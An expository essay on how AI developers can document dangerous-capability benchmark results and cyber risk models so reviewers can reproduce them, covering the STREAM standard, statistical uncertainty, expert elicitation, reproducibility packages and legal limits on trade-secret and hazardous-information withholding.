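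The percentile is of limited use because it compares the question only with others in the same test. A middling question in a very easy test would get the same figure. The share of human experts who answered correctly would be more informative and is probably no more dangerous to publish. For hacking exercises, a developer could give the fastest human team's time, which Cybench already records.

Developers may leave out other sensitive details without losing points if they confirm that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them.

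STREAM doesn't seem to have a second version yet, although its creators expected to update it and thought extending it to cybersecurity would be fairly easy. Guidance from 2026 is broader and less specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft practices for testing language models on any subject. The International Network built on that draft. Neither seems to offer a scoring system like STREAM's, so it is still easier to hold a developer to STREAM.

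### Three reports measured against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three analysts had all helped write STREAM. Two of them scored most of the tests separately (only one scored Gemini's), all three settled the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams could object. The reports came out before STREAM, so the scores measure what developers chose to publish rather than whether they followed the standard.

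For 16 of the 23 criteria in the study's tally (STREAM has 28, but some are alternatives to each other), at least one of the three reports met the minimum, and for eight of those, at least one earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven. This count makes the developers' reporting look better than it was, because it takes the best example of each practice from any of the three reports. One test in the o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another did so for 8 of 22. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report did so for 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report for 5 of 19.

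None of the developers published a sample question, fully described their elicitation, or stated which results would have changed their conclusion about risk. Anthropic, for example, used a private test of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans.

Even a change in a test's format can alter what its scores appear to show. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1 on a virology test where the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A risk modeller working from OpenAI's figures would have seen no progress from o1 to o3.

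Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other papers, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers were probably reporting worse. But the reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had been improving.

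### Why a second run gives a different score

The EU's Code of Practice calls for model evaluations to be reproducible, but a second run of the same test will often give a different score because AI models normally generate text partly at random. Even if evaluators set this randomness to zero, the answers may still vary, for instance because of how the provider's computers group requests.

Two AI models with the same average score can differ greatly in how much their scores vary between runs. On a test of 40 exercises, one model might always solve the same 30 and never solve the other ten, so it would score 30 every time. Another might always solve 20 and have an even chance on each of the rest. It would also average 30, but most of its runs would score between 26 and 34. If attackers can try each exercise five times, the first model still solves 30 and the second solves about 39. A developer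 should therefore save the result of every attempt at every exercise.

Repeated runs, reported with an interval around the average, account for this kind of variation, but not for the uncertainty from choosing these 40 exercises rather than 40 similar ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of an AI model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

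The same calculation gives an interval of 60% to 86% for the ransomware example's score of 30 out of 40. The ratio of 3.0 is much less certain. If the two scores are independent, its interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.3. More runs of the AI model would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the humans having solved only ten exercises.

Careful testing can widen the interval further. The International Network warns against adjusting prompts on the same exercises that produce the final score, and suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the exercises for that score as a starting point. That would be 8 to 12 of the 40. Nine out of 12 is still 75%, but its interval runs from 47% to 91%. A developer with a small test has to choose between a score that may be inflated and one that is very imprecise, and should record which it chose.

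Better statistical methods help somewhat. NIST has used 22 AI models and three benchmarks to test methods that estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores and how hard each question is. These methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

Outside evaluators may not have time for repeated runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't rerun failed tests. Deeper access would save some time, because evaluators who can read an AI model's probability for each possible answer need fewer samples. This probably works better for multiple-choice questions than for long hacking exercises.

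### When the tested version is gone

A reviewer can't rerun a test on an AI model that is no longer available. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to replaced versions important for independent replication. They also point out that an AI model may change a lot in the weeks before release, so the public may never have access to the version evaluators tested.

Preserving the tested version, together with its safeguards, tools and settings, helps reviewers reproduce the results but doesn't guarantee that they will get the same ones. The same AI model can perform worse on different software. The International Network lists compressed weights (the numbers that make up the AI model), bugs and changes in a provider's settings among the causes, and advises evaluators to compare a small sample of results with published scores first. If the exercises allow web searches, an old AI model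 may also do better today because somebody has since posted the solutions.

Before withdrawing a version, a developer could run it and its successor on the same exercises. If the old version solves 30 and the new one 34, a reviewer who can test only the new one at least knows to expect about 34. Similarly, STREAM gives full credit to developers who didn't test the released version only if they estimate how its capabilities differ from those of the version they tested.

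Stored transcripts are cheaper, and with them a reviewer can mark the answers again, look for cheating and see why the AI model failed. But she can't use them to try anything new. If she suspects that the model would have solved 35 exercises with a better prompt, the transcripts may support her suspicion but can't confirm it. Transcripts of dangerous tests may also contain hazardous information, so fewer people will be allowed to see them.

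### From a score to a multiplier

Even a perfectly recorded score doesn't determine the parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which AI models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. Ziosi and colleagues add that real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure, features that are difficult to imitate in tests.

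In the ransomware example, 30 out of 40 could support any of these multipliers:

| Interpretation of the score | Multiplier | Extra losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate of attacks rises as much as the exercise score | 3.0 | €40 million |
| It triples, but only at firms without working defences, which suffer 40% of successful attacks today | 1.8 | €16 million |
| The same, but these firms suffer 30% of successful attacks | 1.6 | €12 million |
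| Most real attacks fail for reasons that the exercises don't test | 1.1 | €2 million |

Only the last two keep the developer under its limit of €15 million.

Real experts disagree by a similar amount. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) gave two groups of cybersecurity experts the same materials. They asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model, given the hardest Cybench exercise the model could solve. Both groups of experts started from a 25% chance without AI. When the hardest exercise was one that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, one group of experts gave final answers between 35% and 45%, and the other gave 27% or 28%.

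The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other group thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained exercise, and that few people know how to use an AI model well. If malware were the only step that AI affected, the first group's answers would give €8 million to €16 million in the ransomware example, and the second group's about €2 million.

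Because Murray and colleagues published the individual answers, readers can check whether discussion caused the difference between the groups. The groups' answers were already far apart before they discussed that exercise, at 35% to 55% against 25% to 30%, although both groups had already discussed an easier one. Two experts also gave lower probabilities for the next exercise, which had taken the fastest team 123 minutes. One of them found it more tedious than creative. An AI model that solves "harder" exercises is therefore not always more useful to an attacker. With only seven experts and 15 minutes per exercise, the percentages are weak evidence.

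*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes estimating risk by multiplying the failure rate in a benchmark by how common the situation is in real life and by the severity of the harm. The estimate is meant to be right only to an order of magnitude. The factor for how common the situation is combines several real-world adjustments, so a developer who recorded only the combined figure would leave out the judgements that reviewers most need to see.

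A better record explains the reasoning in enough detail for someone to disagree with a particular part of it. The expert who answered 1.6 might have written:

> The exercises cover breaking into a system and running code on it, but not phishing, spreading through a network unnoticed, or getting paid. I assume that the success rate triples at firms without working defences and stays the same at other firms. Insurance claims suggest that firms without working defences suffer 30% of successful attacks today, so the multiplier is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. I'm least sure about the tripling, which nobody has tested on a real network. If defended firms also become easier to attack, 1.6 is too low.

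A reviewer can now check the share against the insurance claims. If it is 37.5% instead of 30%, the multiplier is 1.75 and the estimate reaches the limit. She can also calculate how the test's uncertainty affects the estimate. With the share at 30%, replacing the 3 with the ends of its interval, 1.7 and 5.3, gives multipliers of about 1.2 and 2.3, and estimates of €4 million and €26 million.

The record should also name the parameters that no test covers, because a reader who saw only the probabilities would assume that each one was based on a relevant test. Murray and colleagues considered two dozen benchmarks for their nine cyber risk models and rejected most of them, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or AI marking. They used two hacking benchmarks throughout, even for steps such as tricking employees, which neither benchmark tests. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

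Finally, the developer should ask the experts about several possible scores before it runs the test, as Murray and colleagues did with their five levels of capability. If the panel has already said what it would conclude from 10, 20, 30 and 40 solved exercises, the developer can't choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the result. A reviewer who reruns the test and gets 27 can also work out a new multiplier from those answers without reconvening the panel. The experts should be free to change their answers after reading the transcripts, for example if the AI model solved the exercises in an unexpected way, provided that the developer keeps both the original and revised answers.

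## Recording the calculation so that a reviewer can run it again

A reviewer who has the parameters and test results for a risk model still has to combine them exactly as the developer did. In the ransomware example, that takes one line of multiplication. It becomes harder once the developer replaces single values with ranges, because the same ranges can give several different answers.

The register gives the success multiplier a value of 1.6, with a range of 1.1 to 2.4. One common way to use such a range is a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line to the most likely value and then falls in another. Its average is 1.7, which gives €14 million. Another is the PERT distribution, a smoother curve with more weight near the most likely value. Its average is 1.65, which gives €13 million. Multiplying the single values gives €12 million. All three methods are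 legitimate, so a reviewer who has only the register can't know which figure to expect.

### What the package should contain

| Item | In the ransomware example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equations or code | The formula, or the script that runs the simulation, including the shape of each distribution | The reviewer has to guess between €12 million, €13 million and €14 million |
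| Input files | The five parameters and their ranges, in the form that the code reads | She retypes them from a report that may have rounded them |
| Software versions | The programming language and every add-on library | A newer library may turn the same seed into different random values |
| Random seeds | The number that starts each sequence of random values | She can't repeat a run exactly, so small errors look like chance |
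| Intermediate results | 200 AI-assisted attempts, 10 successes without AI, 16 with it | She can see that her total differs, but not where |
| Sensitivity runs | The estimate with the multiplier at 1.1 and at 2.4 | She can't tell which choices the result depends on |
| Change log | Each version, its result, and the decision that it supported | Nobody can say which version the company relied on |

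Developers are probably most likely to neglect the last item. They keep working on a risk model after a decision, so the file on the server soon differs from the one that the managers saw. An invented log might look like this:

| Version | Change | Estimate | Decision supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3 September 2026 | First version, with the team's own guess of 1.3 for the multiplier | €6 million | Continue development |
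| 1.1, 12 October 2026 | Multiplier of 1.6 from the expert panel | €12 million | Release the AI model |
| 1.2, 9 November 2026 | Adds 50 attacks a year that AI makes possible | €20 million | Limit hacking-related help to vetted customers |

If the team had overwritten version 1.1 with version 1.2, an auditor would find a release decision that cites €12 million and a risk model that gives €20 million. She couldn't tell whether the managers had ignored the higher figure or had made their decision before it was calculated.

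### Rerunning the ransomware example

The table below shows four runs of the calculation. The first column of results uses the recorded values, the next two use the ends of the multiplier's range, and the last adds the 50 attacks from version 1.2.

| Step | Multiplier 1.6 | Multiplier 1.1 | Multiplier 2.4 | Multiplier 1.6, with 50 added attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attempts among the original 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
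| Successes among these without AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Successes among these with AI | 16 | 11 | 24 | 16 |
| Successes among the added attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Extra successes because of AI | 6 | 1 | 14 | 10 |
| Extra losses per year | €12 million | €2 million | €28 million | €20 million |

Any reviewer can derive the range of €2 million to €28 million from the register. The €20 million figure is harder to find because the original formula has no term for attacks that happen only because AI is available, and so counts them as zero. If 50 such attacks succeed at the AI-assisted rate of 8%, four more victims lose €2 million each. Even 19 added attacks would push the estimate over the developer's €15 million limit.

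The developer can fix this by putting the missing term into the formula and setting it to zero:

(400 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 + added attacks × 0.08) × €2 million

The result is still €12 million, but the assumption is now a parameter with its own entry in the register, so a reviewer who doubts it can enter a different number. Most structural assumptions are harder to express as a single term, but developers should express them that way wherever they can.

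### How close is close enough?

In one draw of a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer might pick 410 attempts, an AI-assisted share of 0.42, a 4.7% success rate without AI, a multiplier of 1.9 and a cost of €2.1 million, which give a loss of €15.3 million. The next draw might give €6 million. The average over all draws is the expected loss if the ranges describe the real uncertainty.

Two correct runs with different seeds will give slightly different averages, so the developer has to state in advance how large a difference is acceptable. Suppose that the full simulation allows for attackers drawn in by AI and for a few extremely expensive attacks, and that its results have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of €15 million. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of the average, its typical random error, is

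€15 million ÷ √10,000 = €0.15 million

Both runs have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about €0.21 million. Chance alone will produce a gap of more than twice that, €0.42 million, in only about one comparison in twenty, so €0.42 million is a sensible tolerance. A reviewer who gets €13.3 million instead of €13 million can attribute the gap to chance, but a result of €14 million needs an explanation. In this example, the reviewer might have used a triangular distribution while the developer used PERT.

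A reviewer should run the simulation twice, first with the developer's seed and the same software, then with a new seed. The first run should reproduce the developer's figures to the last printed digit, and any discrepancy points to a difference in the code or the inputs. The second should give a result within the tolerance, which shows that the published figure didn't depend on one particular seed.

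A tolerance of €0.42 million is too coarse if the estimate is €14.8 million and the limit is €15 million. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws, so cutting the tolerance to €0.1 million takes about 180,000 draws. A calculation this simple still runs quickly at that size. Rare outcomes need a separate tolerance. If one draw in a thousand exceeds €100 million, a run of 10,000 will contain about ten such draws, but a correct run might contain six or 14.

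The tolerance covers only this random error, not the uncertainty about the multiplier itself.

### An acceptance test

The best way to find out whether the package is complete is to have an outsider try to recover the result from it alone, within the tolerance. She should know statistics and programming, but she doesn't need to know much about ransomware, and she must not have worked on the risk model. She can use her own computer or the developer's. She logs every question she has to ask, the answer, and how long she was stuck.

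The package passes if she recovers the result without help. If she has to ask which distribution the team used for the multiplier, the package fails, even if she then gets exactly €13 million, because the answer changes the estimate by €1 million. If she only asks which of two identical folders to open, the developer should tidy the folders, but the package should still pass. After a failure, the developer corrects the record and finds a different outsider, because the first one now knows the answers.

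The log also lets people measure the undue hardship that Lewis's review group wanted to spare reviewers. They can still disagree about how much hardship is reasonable, but "nine questions and three days" is a much better starting point than a general complaint that the study is inscrutable.

An employee from another department could run the first test cheaply. Someone from outside the company is better for the final test, because colleagues tend to share unwritten habits, such as always using PERT.

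### What insurers and banks have to write down

Insurance is one of two older industries with rules on documenting private risk models. An EU insurer may use an internal model to calculate how much capital it has to hold only if its supervisor approves the model, and documentation is one of the conditions for approval. Article 125 of the 2009 Solvency II Directive requires a detailed outline of the model's theory, assumptions, and mathematical and empirical basis. Insurers also have to describe the circumstances in which the model doesn't work effectively and document major changes to it. The more detailed 2015 regulation adds a standard close to the acceptance test. An independent and knowledgeable third party should be able to understand the model's design and judge whether it complies, and the documentation and inputs should in principle be enough to reproduce the model's outputs.

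American banks used to have a weaker standard than reproducibility. Supervisory letter SR 11-7, issued in 2011, called for enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced that letter on 17 April 2026. Its two-sentence section on documentation lists continuity, tracking recommendations and fixing problems as benefits of adequate documentation, but doesn't define "adequate". Elsewhere, the guidance includes documenting a model's design, assumptions and judgements as part of validation.

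The Federal Reserve guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets, so it probably wouldn't cover the single-value version of the ransomware example, even though a slip such as multiplying by 1.6 instead of 0.6 is most likely in such calculations. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a panel of simulated experts, although an AI risk model isn't itself generative AI.

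Solvency II is a better template for AI than the American approach, but a standard for AI should drop the "in principle" and require someone to try to reproduce the results. The American approach makes some sense for a large bank, which has many models, most of them unimportant. Fully documenting all of them would waste time that reviewers could spend on the few that matter, and the bank can compare many of its models with real outcomes. AI developers have fewer risk models, each may support a release decision, and there are hardly any outcomes to compare them with.

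### Rerunning SaferAI's models

SaferAI's nine cyber risk models are a good test case because SaferAI has published far more of its workings than developers usually do. Murray and colleagues give the equations, the types of distribution (beta for probabilities, PERT for quantities), the sampling procedure and one complete baseline, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms without AI. An attack must get through nine steps that can fail. The most likely probabilities of success at each step, which range from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the victim's data, multiply to 6.4%. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year and each successful attack causes $0.8 million in losses, the total is $102 million a year.

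An outsider can repeat that multiplication in a minute but would have some questions to log. The cost per attack is $815,000 before rounding, which gives $104 million. The ten gangs come from multiplying 32 gangs by 29%, the share of break-ins that start with a software vulnerability. The result is actually 9.3, which lowers the total to $95 million. The team also used 32% instead of 29% for the low and high estimates of the number of gangs. These discrepancies matter little because the number of gangs is estimated at anywhere from 1 to 40.

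The $102 million figure is lower than the expected loss. Murray and colleagues note that they got it by simple multiplication rather than simulation, and they mostly multiplied the most likely values. The ranges extend further above those values than below them, so the averages are higher. The average of a PERT distribution is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest, all divided by six. Treating the published low and high values as the limits gives averages of 13.5 gangs, 229 attempts and $918,000 per attack. Multiplying these by the same 6.4% gives about $180 million. The real average is probably higher still, because the published values are 5th and 95th percentiles and the true limits lie further out.

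Repeating the simulation is harder. For the same attack with AI assistance, the paper summarises 100,000 draws based on the simulated experts' answers. When the attacker uses the best AI models of late 2025, a reviewer who multiplies the most likely values for the nine steps gets an 11% chance of success, but the simulation's most likely value is 1.6%. Both can be correct, because the most likely value of a product can be far below the product of the most likely values when the distributions are wide and lopsided. The reviewer therefore can't use the summary to check the simulation. To rerun it, she needs each simulated expert's separate answers and the curves the team fitted to them.

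The summary does allow one partial check. The simulation should reproduce the baseline for the steps that the team skipped because they were already at least 85% likely to succeed. For "discovery", in which attackers map the victim's network, the baseline is 85% with a range of 70% to 95%. The simulation's most likely value is 81% and its 95th percentile is 88%. For "exfiltration", in which they send the stolen data out, the baseline is 85% with a range of 70% to 90%, but the simulation's values are 91% and 97%. Fitting a smooth curve to three numbers always shifts them a little, but it is odd that one step moved down and the other up. The fitted curves would show whether the fitting caused this or the simulation used different inputs. The two shifts nearly cancel out, so the effect on total losses is small.

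In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI linked to its code for running the simulated experts and promised to release all nine fully estimated risk models "in the coming months". A reviewer can't recover the simulated experts' original answers from the code alone. She also can't easily collect the human panel's answers again, because SaferAI estimates that one such panel costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Any release should include both sets of saved answers.

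A full release would also let outsiders investigate why AI seemed to lower the risk in two scenarios. Besides the supposed operational friction, Murray and colleagues give a statistical reason. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, even if the most likely value stays the same. Anyone with the input files could rerun both scenarios using equally wide ranges and see how much of the decrease remains.

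### Common failures and how to spot them

Spreadsheets often go wrong when someone types a number over a formula, perhaps to test something, and forgets to restore the formula. The sheet still looks normal, and the total may even be right at first. A reviewer can find the problem by changing one input at a time. If she raises the number of attempts from 400 to 500, the estimate should rise from €12 million to €15 million. If it stays at €12 million, someone has typed over a formula that links the number of attempts to the estimate.

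Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a developer's file has a success rate of 4% instead of 5% and a cost of €2.5 million instead of €2 million. The total is still €12 million, so a reviewer who compares only totals will approve it. If the file and the documentation both include intermediate results, she will notice that one has 4.8 extra successes and the other has six. If the errors go unnoticed, the total will be wrong as soon as someone updates only one of the two numbers.

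People notice that a file has been overwritten when it no longer produces the figure in the decision memo, and by then the old version usually can't be recovered. The remedy is to store a read-only copy of the file with each decision, for as long as the rules require, and to record the copy's hash in the change log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.

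Another failure is to update a parameter without updating others that depend on it. SaferAI's baseline seems to contain an example. To estimate how many attacks a gang attempts each year, the team divided the number of past successes by a success rate of about 10%, which gave 350. A second estimate, based on how often a gang needs a ransom to keep going, used the same rate and gave 400. But the finished risk model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would raise the two estimates to about 550 and 625, both above the paper's upper value of 500. The team settled on 200, mostly because of a third estimate that doesn't depend on the success rate, so it might have chosen 200 anyway. If the code had calculated the first two estimates from the success rate, they would have changed with it, and the team would have had to decide whether 200 was still reasonable.

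The hardest failure to spot is a developer deliberately choosing a seed that gives a favourable result. A developer whose true simulated average is €15.1 million could try twenty seeds and publish the lowest result. With 10,000 draws and a standard deviation of €15 million, the lowest result would typically be about €14.8 million, just under the limit. The code, the inputs and the seed would all be genuine, and a reviewer who used that seed would also get €14.8 million. A single run with a new seed might not reveal the problem, because the gap between €14.8 million and €15.1 million is within the tolerance. The reviewer would need a much longer run, or a rule that the developer enters the seed in the change log before running the simulation.

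## Deciding what may be kept secret

An outsider can't take the acceptance test without the whole package, but few developers would publish it. They have two legitimate grounds for withholding parts of it. Some parts may be trade secrets, and others may be hazardous information, which could help someone cause serious harm or defeat a safeguard. The two need different handling because a regulator can read a trade secret without hurting the developer, as long as competitors don't see it, while a working method for getting past a safeguard is dangerous wherever it is stored, including at the regulator. If a developer marks a passage only as "confidential", the reviewer can't tell which of these problems she should help prevent.

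### The legal test for a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943), information must meet three conditions to be a trade secret. People who normally deal with such information must not generally know it or be able to obtain it readily. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US federal test is very similar. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must derive independent economic value from not being generally known.

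A developer can meet the reasonable-steps condition with access controls and confidentiality agreements, so the other two conditions matter more for a risk model. Plenty of information is secret without being valuable. For example, the date the expert panel met may be unknown outside the company, but it has no value to competitors.

| Part of the risk model | Plausible trade secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
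| Training compute | Yes before release, less clearly afterwards | The amount and timing can tell competitors that a new AI model is on its way |
| Data filtering | The recipe, but not the fact that the developer filters | A good filter may take expensive trial and error, but competitors already know that filtering is possible |
| Usage data | Detailed figures, but hardly rounded ones | They show who the customers are and what they use the AI model for |
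| Safeguard design | In part | A detector that took months to build may qualify, but a list of standard techniques doesn't |
| Threat assumptions | Mostly not | In the ransomware example, the 400 attempts and the €2 million come from police, insurers and insurance claims |
| Equations | Rarely | Everyone knows how to multiply five numbers, though an unusual method might qualify |
| Final estimate | Doubtful | A competitor can't build anything with the figure of €12 million |

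Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, the experts' multiplier of 1.6 is a threat assumption that isn't public, and a competitor who obtained it could avoid paying for its own panel, which SaferAI puts at $10,000. That saving has commercial value, but it is tiny compared with the cost of training an AI model.

A developer might also defend keeping its final estimate secret on the grounds that a high risk estimate could drive customers away. The directive's preamble treats harm to a company's business or financial interests as a sign of commercial value. But the better reading is that the value has to come from an advantage over competitors, because otherwise any bad news about a product would be a trade secret.

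The directive also protects combinations, so a risk model made entirely of public facts may still be secret as a whole if nobody else has put those facts together in the same way. Because the secret is the combination, the developer could still release individual parts, such as the €2 million figure and its source.

A company may have to disclose even a valid trade secret, because the directive leaves in place any EU or national rules that require disclosure to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. A regulator who asks for the developer's customer figures therefore only has to show that some rule entitles her to see them, even if they are trade secrets.

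### What competitors could learn

Developers' first argument for secrecy is that they have few other ways to protect their work. AI technologies get relatively little intellectual property protection, according to attorneys in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, so companies increasingly rely on trade secret lawsuits.

Some disclosures would help competitors. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, review what developers could disclose about the AI models they use internally. How a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, and a description of how it uses its models could give competitors new ideas. Competitors who learn that a developer has moved a lot of computing power to internal research might feel compelled to do the same, which would speed up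 a race that many people already consider too fast.

But most of a risk model contains little information about how to build AI. The ransomware example is mainly about criminals, their victims and what attacks cost. Only two of its five parameters, the share of attempts that use the AI model and the success multiplier, depend on the AI model, and knowing both would not help a competitor train a better model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of the real conflicts by publishing summaries, briefly delaying the release of some details, and giving the rest to auditors and regulators.

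A developer also faces no penalty for marking a whole appendix as confidential when half of it is public knowledge. Readers who suspect this can't check, because they can't see the appendix. Without some penalty, a cautious legal department will mark everything as confidential.

### Would disclosure make developers less candid?

Charnock and colleagues also worry that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would have to report. In the ransomware example, a team that expects to see its work in the newspapers might never ask whether AI draws in new attackers. This seems a more serious objection than the one about competitors, because a reviewer can eventually get access to a secret analysis but not to one that nobody carried out.

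A partial answer is to keep some reviews confidential, which Charnock and colleagues expect would make developers more open with reviewers. Jackson and colleagues report two more suggestions from their workshop. One is legal protection, called a safe harbour, for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. The other is an independent body that collects reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does this for aviation, where companies had hesitated to share data directly with regulators. The participants wanted the AI body to be outside both government and industry. NASA is a government agency but doesn't regulate airlines, so the feature to copy is probably the separation from enforcement.

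A documentation standard can also help by requiring developers to answer certain questions. If the register must have an entry for attackers whom AI draws in, a reviewer can see when the developer has left it blank, though the developer can still write something bland.

A company that keeps a candid risk analysis secret may still not act on it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which deliberately obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years while patients continued to take it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on similar histories from consumer products and energy. It recommends that policymakers set clear standards for what AI companies publish, and that independent parties verify the companies' safety claims and risk assessments.

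### xAI v. Bonta

The main American court case on compulsory disclosure by AI developers concerns training data, not risk models. California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics that include the data's sources, its size and how it was cleaned. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In its motion to block the law, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company said that disclosure "hands competitors a roadmap".

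Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but faulted xAI for "generalized, abstract pleading". In its complaint, xAI conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap but argued that the differences are commercially important. According to PPC Land, the complaint never alleged that xAI's own datasets were unique or of unusual size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It probably didn't help that xAI had posted a short summary the day after suing. The company says that the summary revealed no trade secrets but that the law demands more.

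xAI came closer on free speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on that point, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to. He regarded the summaries as probably commercial speech, meaning information that helps people choose between products, and so applied a less demanding test than the one that xAI wanted.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers still have to post their summaries. California maintains that xAI has yet to identify a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors which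 data to collect. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a decision for xAI would leave the underlying constitutional questions open.

The lesson about specificity also applies to risk models, so a developer who wants to withhold its experts' answers should be able to say what they contain that competitors don't already know. The free speech argument applies less directly, because Judge Bernal treated the California law as making companies speak to the public, which is different from making them report to the government. A rule that required developers to show their risk models only to a regulator would presumably be less vulnerable to that argument.

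Another Ninth Circuit decision may be more worrying for anyone who wants risk estimates published. In November 2026 the court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A published AI risk estimate looks more like a statement about financial risk than like a list of data sources.

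### How the NRC makes companies justify secrecy

Reactor companies also have trade secrets, and the NRC has to use them in decisions that the public is entitled to understand. Under the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 2.390, a company that wants to withhold information must mark the passages and explain its claim in an affidavit. An officer or senior manager specifically responsible for reviewing the information must sign it.

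The affidavit has to state the harm that publication would cause and where in the document the information appears. It also has to address several specific points:

- whether the company has kept the information confidential, and whether companies customarily do
- whether the information is available from public sources
- whether publication would be likely to cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position, given what the information is worth, what it cost to develop, and how easily others could obtain or duplicate it

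The NRC then decides whether the claim is valid. If it is, the NRC must still weigh the company's interest against the public's right to know the basis for the proposed action and its effects. If the NRC rejects the claim, it gives reasons and sets a date for release. The NRC can let people with a legitimate interest inspect information withheld from the public under a protective agreement or order.

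Companies typically file two versions of the same document. The proprietary version has brackets around the secret passages, and the public version has the same brackets with nothing inside. Some reactor suppliers mark each bracket with a letter that refers to one of the reasons in the affidavit. Readers of the public version can therefore see where the gaps are, roughly how large they are, and why each passage was withheld.

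This would work well for AI risk models. A developer's lawyers might mark the ransomware formula as confidential, but a senior manager is less likely to swear that a formula that only multiplies its inputs is unavailable from public sources. However, affidavits can turn into boilerplate, and developers can still benefit from overclaiming if nobody at the agency has time to read the affidavits carefully. Affidavits also deal only with competitive harm, so a developer who wants to withhold hazardous information needs a different justification.

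### Kinds of hazardous information

The outline of a harm pathway is usually the least dangerous part of a risk model. In a ransomware attack, for example, criminals get into a network, spread through it, lock the files and demand payment. Newspapers regularly describe these steps. A developer can publish an outline like this unless the pathway itself is new.

Detailed steps are much more dangerous, because a reader could learn from them how to carry out each stage and what to do when it fails. A risk model rarely needs them, since it needs the probability that a step succeeds, and the developer can state that without explaining how to carry out the step. The details tend to be in the evidence for that probability, such as transcripts of tests in which an AI model gave dangerous answers.

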